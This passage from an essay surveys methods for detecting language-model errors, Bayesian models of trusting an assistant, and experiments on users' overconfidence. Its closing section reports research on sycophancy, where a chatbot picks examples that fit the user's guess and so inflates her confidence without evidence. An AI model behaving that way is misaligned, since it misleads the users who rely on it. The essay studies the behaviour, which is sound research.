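Both halves of the result concern behavior in the limit, with unlimited time and computing power, noiseless labels and no questions put to the model. More importantly, the detector gives one verdict on the whole model, and that verdict is "yes" if the model can produce even one falsehood, as nearly every real assistant can. The theorem does not address whether a particular answer is false, which is what a user wants to know, or the easier problem of ranking answers by how likely they are to be true. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying detectors that test only whether the error rate exceeds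 some threshold. The result also does not cover detectors with tools for checking a particular claim against a trustworthy source, and such a check would act much like a label. It does give a reason to expect signals trained on known errors to do better than signals without such training.

### Signals that accompany an answer

Researchers have tested four main kinds of signal.

The simplest method for detecting a language model's false answers uses token probabilities. The model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Combining the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives a score for the whole answer, and a low score suggests an error. The method needs only one answer, but many companies do not let outsiders see the probabilities. The score also depends on how likely the wording was, so a true answer that could be phrased in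 twenty ways may score lower than a false one with a single natural phrasing.

Stated confidence is easier to get, because the user can ask the model for a percentage along with its answer or rely on phrases such as "I think". In a variant called P(True), the user shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads off the probability of the word "True". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) averaged results over five models and found that, on every dataset tested, confidence expressed in words separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities or agreement between samples did.

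Because a model writes with some randomness, its answers to the same question can be sampled several times and checked for agreement. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong, when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls such answers confabulations. They occur when a model lacks the relevant knowledge but answers anyway, and they change arbitrarily between attempts.

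Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. The method draws several answers and groups two together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. It then computes −Σ p ln p over the groups, where p is a group's share of the answers. The entropy is 0 if ten answers all agree and about 1.03 if they split five, three and two. The method's main drawback is that the model must answer each question many times.

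A probe is a small classifier that reads the network's internal state. Researchers collect answers they have marked as true or false, record the numbers inside the network when it produced each answer, and train the probe to predict the mark. This method requires access to the network and labelled errors, and the probe may learn features of its training questions that do not carry over to others.

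Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared these methods on science and trivia questions, using four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They called an error consistent if the model gave the same wrong answer in 15 further samples, and inconsistent otherwise. The table shows the range of areas under the curve across the models and question sets, where 0.5 is chance.

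| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The middle column is strong evidence against premise 1. When a model's error changes between attempts, several signals distinguish it from the true answers quite well, whatever its tone. A user who sees a single answer in an even tone may have no sign of whether it is true, but she can get one by asking the same question several times in fresh conversations.

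### Errors that repeat

Consistent errors are much harder to catch. Semantic entropy fails on them almost by definition, since the researchers selected errors on which every sample agreed. Some of the areas are below 0.5 because the true answers vary a little and the consistent errors do not, so the errors score as slightly more reliable. The drops in the other rows are more informative. Token probability falls to near chance, and even a probe trained on labelled errors with full access to the network separates true answers from false ones less well.

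For this class of errors, premise 1 is nearly true for anyone outside the company that runs the model. The errors may come from common misconceptions in the training text, though Tan and colleagues leave the cause open.

Across nine Qwen and Llama models, inconsistent errors became much rarer as model size increased, while the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The larger models therefore made fewer errors overall, but a greater share of them were consistent, and repeating the question cannot expose those. The models were open ones from 2024 with at most 72 billion parameters, and the trend may not continue in the much larger systems now in use.

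The February 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues gives some evidence about more capable models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, independently, then judged whether its two answers were consistent and abstained if they were not. The published scores imply the following error rates when the question mentions no penalty.

| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
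|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

For the first three models, the check removed about two-thirds of the errors and a much smaller share of the right answers. Gemini 3 Pro still answered about 70% of the questions after the check, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 72% to about 87%. But two-thirds of Claude Opus 4.5's errors survived the check. Two samples are a much weaker test of consistency than sixteen, so some of the surviving errors might have changed on a third attempt.

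Different models often make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which one Qwen model erred consistently. Adding a probe of a second model raised the area under the ROC curve for detecting consistent errors in every comparison they made.

### Stated confidence in recent models

Stated confidence is the easiest signal for ordinary users to get, but its quality varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to give a percentage confidence with each answer to 200 multiple-choice questions. Some questions were about physical scenarios or arithmetic. Others asked for a particular word in a famous book, or for something nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a street kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Someone who guessed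 at random among the four options and said 25% each time would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. Five of the 15 did worse than random guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat these scores as measures of calibration, but a Brier score also reflects accuracy and separation. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, so the same model could have scored about 0.143 by stating 82.7% every time. Its varying percentages improved on that by about 0.04. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105 with an accuracy of only 70.5%. The constant policy would have given the volunteer 0.208, so the human percentages brought an improvement of about 0.10. The two scores are almost equal, but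 the volunteer's confidence contributed more than twice as much to the result. One person's performance on 200 questions can't establish how people compare with models in general, but it does show how a good score can come mostly from accuracy.

Work on research mathematics shows the opposite pattern, poor calibration with some separation. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose and attempt open geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, its average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it settled 9 (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time.

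The ranking was still useful, with an area under the curve of 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or above, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician who had this record could replace the inflated percentages with realistic ones and use them to decide which problems to try first. However, nine successes are too few to estimate the area precisely, and some of the solved problems shared a method. The model also gave these percentages before attempting the problems, and a model might be better or worse at rating a finished proof.

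A model's stated probabilities can separate its true answers from its false ones about as well as its internal signals do. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tests both in a model with 8 billion parameters that answers forecasting questions. The area under the ROC curve was 0.756 for a probe of the model's internal signals and 0.758 for its stated probabilities, so they ranked the forecasts about equally well. The stated probabilities were less well calibrated. When the model stated 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time. On questions drawn from a different news source, the area for the stated probabilities fell to 0.587, little better than chance.

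### A system with a confidence score for each output

Some scientific instruments are designed to indicate how reliable each part of their output is, which a language model's prose does not do. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, scores each amino acid in the protein chain from 0 to 100. The score estimates how closely the predicted structure around that amino acid would match one determined by experiment. A biologist can therefore rely on a high-scoring core and set aside a low-scoring loop in the same prediction. The score covers only local structure, so a protein can score high throughout even when AlphaFold has placed two of its large parts wrongly relative to each other. AlphaFold gives a separate estimate of the error in relative positions.

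AlphaFold can estimate its own errors largely because biologists had already determined the structures of many proteins by experiment. During training, its developers could measure the error in each part of a prediction and train the system to estimate it. Probes also depend on labelled errors of this kind. Developers of a general assistant have known answers for trivia and exam questions, but not for most of what people ask it. Its confidence signals therefore have to carry over from questions where developers can check them to questions where nobody has, and the forecasting model's drop from 0.758 to 0.587 occurred when only the source of the news changed.

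## How much to believe a source of unknown reliability

Most users don't know how accurate an assistant is, so they cannot simply match their credence to its accuracy. They have to estimate its accuracy, often from a few answers they happened to check and sometimes from only the answer in front of them.

### A source that is either reliable or random

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann set out a simple model of this situation in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their model, a source is either reliable and always reports the truth, or a randomizer whose answers have no connection with the facts, and the user doesn't know which. Real assistants are neither infallible nor random, but the model suits someone who knows almost nothing about how her source goes wrong.

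Let h be the user's credence in a hypothesis before she asks about it, r her credence that the source is reliable, and a the probability that a randomizer answers "yes". If the hypothesis is true, she can get a "yes" either from a reliable source (probability r) or from a randomizer that happens to say it (probability a(1 − r)). If the hypothesis is false, she can get it only from a randomizer. Bayes' theorem then gives her credence after a "yes":

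h(r + a(1 − r)) / [h(r + a(1 − r)) + (1 − h)a(1 − r)]

Suppose h is 0.3 and both r and a are 0.5. A "yes" has a probability of 0.75 if the hypothesis is true and 0.25 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Her credence should therefore rise from 0.3 to 0.5625, even though she thinks the source is as likely as not to be worthless. In this model, the strong claim is correct only for a user who is certain that the source is a randomizer.

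The result also depends on a, the probability that a randomizer outputs "yes". If a is 0.9, her credence should rise only to about 0.48, and if a is 0.1, it should rise to about 0.83. When a question has many possible answers, a is small because a random source is unlikely to give any particular one. If the user gives each of 100 authors a probability of 0.01 and a randomizer picks among them evenly, an answer from a source with an r of 0.5 should raise her credence in the named author from 0.01 to about 0.5.

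The "yes" should also change her opinion of the source. A reliable source would say "yes" only if the hypothesis was true, which she thought 30% likely, while a randomizer would say it half the time. Her credence that the source is reliable therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.375, even though she is now more confident of the hypothesis. In general, a "yes" raises her trust in the source when her prior credence in the hypothesis (h) is greater than the randomizer's chance of saying "yes" (a), and lowers it when h is smaller.

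### A second report

Suppose the user now gets a second "yes". How much it adds depends on where it came from.

| Origin of the second "yes" | Probability of both if true | Probability of both if false | Likelihood ratio | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source, repeating a fixed answer | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.56 |
| Same source, answering afresh | 0.625 | 0.125 | 5 | 0.68 |
| Independent source | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 9 | 0.79 |

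A source with a fixed answer would give "yes" again whatever the facts, so the repetition adds nothing. If the same source produces a new answer each time, a randomizer would give "yes" twice only a quarter of the time, so the second "yes" is evidence that the source is reliable and raises the user's trust in it from 0.375 to about 0.55. A second "yes" adds the most when it comes from an independent source, because if the hypothesis were false, both sources would have to be randomizers that happened to give "yes".

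If the same source answers "no" the second time, it must be a randomizer, since a reliable source in this model never contradicts itself. The user's credence in the claim should then return to 0.3.

### Asking a model twice

If a user repeats a question to a language model in the same conversation, the second "yes" may be little more than a copy, because the model is continuing a text that includes its first answer. The middle row of the table applies to a second answer from a fresh conversation only if an unreliable source has no tendency to repeat itself. If an unreliable model gives its first answer again three times out of four, the two answers together have a likelihood ratio of about 3.7 instead of 5, and the user's credence should be 0.61.

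How often errors repeat varies with the model and the question. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two sizes of the open model Qwen3, each with its reasoning mode on and off. Each version answered every problem eight times, and Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. On a set of hard science questions with four options, where evenly spread errors would match a third of the time, wrong answers matched 61–65% of the time with reasoning off and 74–77% with it on. On competition mathematics problems with no listed options, they matched 10–14% of the time with reasoning off and 19–26% with it on. A repeated answer is therefore better evidence when there are many possible wrong answers.

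Reasoning raised the matching rate in all ten comparisons. It also made the models more accurate. On average across the comparisons, the share of problems that the models got right less than half the time fell from about 37% to 14%. A user of a reasoning model should therefore start with more confidence in its first answer and gain less confidence from hearing it again.

A model's answers can agree with one another and still often be wrong. Althoubi cites work by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on the same science questions even when more than 80% of its answers agreed. The figure is rough because the data came from students' separate runs, which did not record the exact version of the model. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that a wrong answer can dominate the samples only if the model's errors concentrate on it. If no wrong answer ever took more than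 half of the total probability of error, no wrong answer could have a probability above 50%, and agreement above that level would guarantee the truth. The user can't tell whether this condition holds without knowing the right answer. On questions where the most common answer was wrong, the errors were so concentrated that the guarantee would typically have required agreement above about 67–75%.

The abstention experiment by Kalai and colleagues showed that asking twice is still worthwhile, because if the two answers conflict, the user knows that at least one is wrong.

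### Asking a second model

A different model would provide the bottom row of the table if its errors were independent of the first model's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested for such independence in two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In Helm, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In the other collection, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors matched.

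Tan and colleagues found that a second model shared only 9.6% of a first model's consistent errors. This is compatible with the result from Kim and colleagues, who counted only questions that both models got wrong. The 9.6% is a share of all the questions the first model consistently got wrong, including those the second got right. To judge what a second opinion is worth, a user needs to know how often the second model is wrong when the first is, and how often their wrong answers match.

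Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and they give the same answer. If their errors are independent and evenly spread, the second model repeats a wrong answer from the first only one time in 15, and the user should raise her credence in the answer from 0.8 to 0.98. If two wrong answers match 60% of the time, she should raise it to 0.96. If the second model is also wrong on 60% of the questions the first gets wrong, she should raise it only to 0.91. In this example, the models' tendency to miss the same questions lowers her final credence more than their tendency to give the same wrong answer does.

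Larger panels have the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The vote may still be the better choice for a user who doesn't know which model is best. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that combining models improves accuracy only to the extent that their errors differ. It also finds that agreement among samples from one model can be a better calibrated signal than agreement among several models, even when the several models are right more often.

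Choosing a model from another company gives only limited protection against shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company, but only by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the other collection, after allowing for features such as accuracy. When models judge other models' answers, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that judges from different providers are about as correlated as those from the same one. Comparing the models' writing is a more direct approach. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how well a compression program could exploit patterns shared by the answers of 38 models to open-ended prompts. On ten other tests, agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the pairs with the most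 similar text and 0.086 for the least similar, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so even the least similar pairs were not fully independent.

### Estimating accuracy from a record

The direct way to learn a source's accuracy is to check some of its answers. A user with no initial opinion can treat every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). If she checks n answers and finds k of them right, her expected accuracy is (k + 1)/(n + 2). With 45 right out of 50, it is 46/52, or about 0.885. The true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying between about 0.79 and 0.96, but her credence in a single new answer to a question of the same kind depends only on the expected accuracy, so it should be about 0.885.

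The starting assumption matters a great deal before any checks but has little influence after 50. A more trusting user, who began with an expected accuracy of two-thirds, might end at 0.887. The uniform prior has an average of 0.5, so on a yes-no question with even odds, an answer from an untested source should not change the user's belief at all. The strong claim would then be right about her, but only because she thinks the source is as likely to be worse than chance as better. That would be a strange opinion of a widely used assistant, and the claim would still be wrong for questions with many possible answers.

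Suppose the user checks 300 answers and finds no errors. If the error rate were 1%, the probability of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so she can put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the error rate. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks, a shortcut called the rule of three. Her estimate of the error rate would be lower than the bound, at 1 in 302 under the uniform prior. To lower the bound to 0.1%, she would need about 3,000 checks without an error.

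These figures all assume that the checked answers are a random sample of the kind of answer she is now relying on. But users often check what is easy to check, such as facts they half remember, and then rely on the assistant for things they couldn't check. Suppose all her checks were on history, and she now asks a yes-no question about medicine. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the history record carries over, and that otherwise the assistant is no better than a coin toss. With 45 right out of 50, her credence should be 0.6 × 0.885 + 0.4 × 0.5, or about 0.73. With 300 right out of 300, it should be about 0.80, and more history checks could not raise it above 0.80 unless they also made her think the record was more likely to carry over. Ten checks on medicine might improve her estimate more than another thousand on history. It is difficult to decide which past questions count as the same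 kind, and she cannot do so from these statistics alone.

### Two users who both hold 0.8

Suppose one user has checked 1,000 of the assistant's answers and found 800 right. Another has checked none, but guesses from its reputation that it is right about 80% of the time. Both should give the next answer a credence of about 0.8 and accept the same bets on it. Their credences differ in resilience, which is how little a credence changes in response to new evidence.

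We can treat the second user's guess as equivalent to five checks by using a beta distribution with parameters 4 and 1. Both users now check ten more answers and find five of them wrong. The first user's expected accuracy falls from about 0.80 to 0.796, and the second user's falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Both changes are reasonable, because each user gives the new checks the right weight relative to what she already had.

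The difference also matters before any new evidence arrives, if the users rely on many answers at once. The first user should think there is about a 3% chance that at least half of the next ten answers will be wrong. The second user should put the chance at about 13%, because she has not ruled out that the assistant is much worse than she guesses, in which case many of the ten would likely be wrong. She should also think it more likely that all ten are right, at 29% against 11%. Someone whose report depends on ten answers and can tolerate one error but not five has a good reason to prefer the tested assistant, even though her credence in each answer would be the same for either assistant.

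Resilience affects whether more checking is worthwhile. One more check can hardly change the first user's credence, while a single error would lower the second user's from 0.8 to 0.67. But resilience is not a separate reason to raise or lower a credence. An extremely well-tested coin has a resilient 0.5 probability of landing heads, and the testing is no reason to bet more heavily on heads.

### Treating a source as a thermometer

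The philosopher Roger White asked in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009) how far people should treat beliefs, including their own, as they treat a thermometer's readings. White uses "reliability" to mean a thermometer's objective propensity to read correctly, which can differ from its record through bad luck. Someone unsure of that propensity can average its possible values, weighting each by its probability. If a user thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is 90% accurate, a 30% chance that it is 70% accurate and a 20% chance that it is 50% accurate, its expected reliability is 76%.

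In *Respecting All The Evidence*, Sliwa and Horowitz take from White the principle that a user's credence in a reading should equal the expected reliability of the process, given that this was the reading. The last condition makes the rule Bayes' theorem applied to an instrument. Without it, the user who had good reason to think the first river was shorter would still put 0.8 on the assistant's answer, and ignore what she already knew about rivers.

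The two-thermometer view becomes controversial when people apply it to their own reasoning, as they must to weigh that reasoning against an instrument's. Suppose the user works out the answer to a yes-no question herself and the assistant disagrees. If she is right 70% of the time on such questions, the assistant is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, then on this view she should give the assistant's answer a credence of 0.63. White noted that the view doesn't allow her to favour her own conclusion unless she already had reason to think herself more reliable than the assistant.

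Sliwa and Horowitz object that the thermometer rule ignores the evidence itself. In their example, two doctors study the same medical data, which support dose B over dose A. Anton correctly concludes that B is right, but Anna concludes that A is. Both then learn, from a source they have every reason to believe, that they have eaten something that makes doctors right only 60% of the time. Under the thermometer rule, each should give 0.6 to their own conclusion, and both count as fully rational if they do, although only Anton read the data properly. Sliwa and Horowitz would instead assign the 0.6 to the conclusion the data really support, so Anna should give 0.6 to dose B.

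Schoenfield (2015) argues in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* that both versions face difficulties. The first makes it too easy to be rational. In a wide range of cases, anyone highly confident of a conclusion would count as rational so long as she had an equally high opinion of her own reliability. Under the second, Anna should favour a dose that she did not judge to be right, and Schoenfield finds no good motivation for that.

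Any such rule also needs an independence condition. Schoenfield describes a pilot who calculates that he has enough fuel, then hears that pilots at his altitude are only 50% reliable at such calculations because they lack oxygen. He replies that his calculation shows he has enough fuel, so this must be one of the times he got it right. He is relying on the reasoning that the warning put in doubt. A user makes the same mistake if she dismisses the assistant's total because her own sum came out differently, when she has reason to think the assistant adds at least as well as she does.

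Christensen (2016), in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, illustrates the limits of this condition with a case about guests at a party. If a friend doubts a conclusion, one can dismiss the doubt by repeating the deduction when the friend never saw the premises and relied on general statistics about parties, but not when the friend saw the same premises. Likewise, a user who has a decisive document can dismiss the doubts of an assistant that answered from general patterns. Christensen also denies that reliability is a single number. A thermometer may read too high in direct sunlight, and a forecaster who is planning a picnic may underestimate the chance of rain, so learning of her bias should raise her credence in rain. He suggests asking what credence one would have if one set aside the disputed reasoning but took account of its conclusion and everything known about how such conclusions go wrong.

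*Some Resistance to the Idealized Thermometer Model* (2016) suggests that a later version of Christensen's model, designed for disagreements that the simple version can't handle, may be incomplete in much the same way and explains less. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* argues that people who treat their own reasoning as an instrument cannot coherently allow for rational uncertainty about what rationality requires. Both objections concern doubt about one's own reasoning, so they don't count against deferring to an assistant's expected reliability when the user has no evidence of her own on the question.

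### Judging a source by how plausible it sounds

A user with no answer key may judge an assistant by whether its answers fit what she already believes. Bovens and Hartmann's model allows this, since a surprising "yes" lowered the user's trust from 0.5 to 0.375. This is reasonable in principle, because an assistant that says Paris is in Spain deserves less trust on other matters.

If a user judges a source by how well its reports fit what she already believes, her mistakes can distort her trust in it. Suppose two users put the same question to the same source, each with an r and an a of 0.5. One starts with a credence of 0.9 in the hypothesis and the other with 0.1. After a "yes", the first user's trust in the source rises to 0.64 and the second user's falls to 0.17. They then ask about something unrelated, on which both have a credence of 0.5, and get another "yes". If they rely on their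 new levels of trust, the first user's credence should rise to 0.82 and the second's to 0.58. Both have heard the same reports, and one of them was badly wrong at the start, but they can't tell from the reports which one.

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow tested this way of learning in computer simulations, using a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson in which a source can have any accuracy from 0 to 1. The simulated user began with an expected accuracy of two-thirds, received ten reports on one hypothesis, and revised both her credence and her trust after each. A second user had the same initial trust but never revised it. Over the whole range of true accuracies, the two ended with almost equally accurate beliefs. Neither could detect a source that was usually wrong, because consistent falsehoods look the same as consistent truths to someone who starts out mildly trusting. The researchers later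 found much the same with a version of Bovens and Hartmann's model.

Knowing in advance how often hypotheses of that kind are true helped the simulated user estimate the source's accuracy, especially when nearly all or nearly none of them were true. But her beliefs about the hypothesis improved only a little, because in those extreme cases she could have done about as well by ignoring the reports.

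A user can also easily count the same agreement twice. In the earlier example, the first "yes" took her credence to 0.5625 and her trust to 0.375. If she puts those numbers back into the formula when the same source gives a fresh "yes", she gets 0.74, but the correct figure is 0.68. The formula assumes that the truth of the hypothesis and the reliability of the source are unrelated. After the first report they are related, because the source can be reliable only if the hypothesis is true. To get the right figure, she must start from her original 0.3 and 0.5 and consider both reports together. She can avoid the problem by checking the source against answers she has established another way, because her estimate of its accuracy then does not depend on whether she already believed what it told her.

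## How far users' confidence outruns the evidence

The argument for the strong claim assumes that a user's credence rises when she receives an answer. Experiments support this, but it is harder to establish whether her credence rises too far, partly because researchers measure different things. Some measure credence by asking participants how likely an answer is to be right, or how confident they are in it. Others measure reliance, which is whether participants adopt the system's answer, or ask participants how much they trust the system.

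Reliance and trust are poor guides to credence. Someone who adopts an answer may have a credence in it of 0.55 or 0.97. Trust ratings do not predict reliance well either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between participants' trust in an AI system and their tendency to follow its advice was 0.425, so trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in reliance. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or getting no advice. Participants judged the chatbots more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but their donations did not differ across the three conditions. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that a general trust rating can show that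 trust is excessive only if researchers compare it with what the system can do.

### Reading a model's explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured credence directly. They showed each of 301 people in the United States a language model's answers to 40 questions and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and the mini version of GPT-4o, all now several generations old. The researchers also recorded the probability each model gave to its own answers, but did not show participants these probabilities.

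The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with areas under the curve of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, little better than chance. Much of the information in the probabilities was therefore either missing from the explanations or too subtle for readers to use.

Participants tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. For GPT-3.5, the average gap between their confidence and the share of correct answers was about 29 percentage points. The gap was just as large for people who considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic.

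The choice of questions explains part of this overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions so that the models' confidence ranged fairly evenly from low to high, which brought in more hard questions than a random sample would have. The models answered only 50% to 63% of the selected questions correctly. Someone who expected the models' usual accuracy would have seemed overconfident here, even if that expectation was sensible for everyday use. The choice of questions explains less of the difference in how well participants and models separated right answers from wrong ones, because both were judging the same answers.

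A further experiment varied the length of the explanations. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest used about nine words to give only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Longer explanations made participants more confident that the answer was right, but the area under the curve was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest. The strong claim fits this added confidence well, because the researchers had set the length without regard to whether the answer was right, so length alone was no evidence of truth.

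Wording also had a large effect. Participants rated answers that began "I am not sure" least likely to be correct, those that began "I am somewhat sure" more likely, and those that began "I am sure" most likely. Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording followed the model's real confidence, by keeping only the judgments in which the two happened to match. In these judgments, participants' confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is encouraging evidence for honest hedging, but it is a simulation, since no participant used an assistant that consistently matched its wording to its confidence.

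The matched wording did not improve participants' own answers. Participants answered the multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's answers, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Recognising that an answer is doubtful does not give a person a better one, so telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones more reliably would have been more useful if participants could have declined to answer or looked the question up.

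### When the assistant is almost always wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied an extreme case by choosing questions that the language model Step 3.5 Flash nearly always got wrong. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and always let them decline to answer. Some participants could also see the model's answers.

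One of the experiments also measured credence by asking participants after each question how confident they were. The table shows the results when no money was at stake.

| | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% |
| Average confidence (0–100) | 29.6 | 75.9 |

Without the AI, average confidence was within two points of accuracy. With it, average confidence exceeded accuracy by about 66 points. People who would otherwise have declined could explain only a little of the rise. Even if everyone who declined without the AI reported zero confidence, the average for the others would have been only about 36.

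These participants were badly calibrated, but they may not have reasoned badly. Someone who believes an assistant is right about three times in four, and has no reason to think film details are an exception, should have a credence of about 0.75 in its answers. Her mistake would be to apply a general success rate to an unusually hard kind of question. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right. Still, participants with the AI gave fewer correct answers than those without it, so some must have given up correct answers they could have reached alone.

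Financial incentives slightly reduced participants' deference to the AI. When participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and saw a reminder before every question, they asked for the AI's answer 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3. Their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%, and the share of questions they declined to answer rose from 2% to 8%. Participants with the same incentives but no AI declined 41%.

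### Examples that fit what the user already thinks

An assistant can also raise a user's confidence without telling her anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) examines how this can happen through sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its responses to the user's views, often at the expense of truth. In the analysis, a user states a hypothesis and the chatbot replies with examples chosen to fit it. The user treats these examples as a fair sample of the world and updates her confidence in the hypothesis by Bayes' theorem.

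Suppose a user is trying to find a rule about sequences of three numbers between 1 and 20, and knows that 2-4-6 fits it. She gives a credence of 0.5 to a narrow rule, "even numbers that go up by two", and 0.5 to a broad rule, "any three even numbers". The narrow rule allows 8 sequences and the broad rule allows 1,000. She tells a chatbot that she suspects the narrow rule, and it replies that 8-10-12 also fits.

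The chatbot picked 8-10-12 to suit the user's guess, and would have picked a similar example whichever rule was true. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and her credence in the narrow rule should stay at 0.5. If the chatbot had instead drawn its example at random from the sequences the true rule allows, the probability of 8-10-12 would have been 1/8 under the narrow rule and 1/1,000 under the broad one. The likelihood ratio would then have been 125, and her credence in the narrow rule should have risen from 0.5 to about 0.99.

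The strong claim is correct in this case, because her credence has nearly doubled while her warrant for it has not changed. The chatbot would have been just as likely to give the same output if her hypothesis were false. Her only mistake is a false assumption about how the chatbot selects its examples. Her arithmetic is correct, and she could make this mistake without any bias towards her own ideas.

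Batista and Griffiths prove that such conversations leave the average credence of a population of users unchanged. Suppose that half of the users guess the narrow rule and half the broad one. Those who guess the narrow rule end with a credence of about 0.99 in it. Those who guess the broad rule receive an example drawn from its 1,000 sequences, and 992 of these would reduce their credence in the narrow rule to 0. The other 8 would raise it to about 0.99. The average credence in the narrow rule is still exactly 0.5, yet every user is now at least 99% sure of one rule or the other, and about half of them are wrong. The result holds generally because users guess each hypothesis in proportion to their credence in it and the examples are drawn from those guesses, so each kind of example turns up exactly as often as users expected. If the examples were drawn from the true rule, credence would move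 towards the hypothesis that best matches that rule.

To test the prediction, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a version of this game, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The true rule was that all three numbers were even. Participants first saw 2-4-6, proposed a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct, a measure of their credence. The chatbot, GPT-5.1, then supplied two more sequences, and participants proposed a rule and rated it again after each. The table shows how many discovered the true rule and how their confidence changed between the first and last ratings.

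| How the sequences were chosen | Discovered the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To break the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| By the chatbot with no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The researchers told the hypothesis-confirming chatbot to use only sequences that also fit the true rule. Checking each sequence would therefore have revealed no error. Participants were misled because the chatbot left out sequences such as 2-8-14, which fit the true rule but not the usual guesses. Random sequences often contradicted a mistaken guess. Confidence fell sharply in the group that received them, which was mostly appropriate because about 70% of that group still had the wrong rule at the end.

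The default chatbot raised confidence by only 5.4 points on average, so most of the 62-point gap between it and the random condition comes from random sequences lowering confidence. The difference in discovery rates between users shown sequences that fit their hypothesis and users shown sequences that broke it could also be due to chance. More people dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose hypotheses the chatbot confirmed. But even if none of that 16.1% had discovered the rule, the random group's discovery rate would still have been about 25%, more than four times the default chatbot's.

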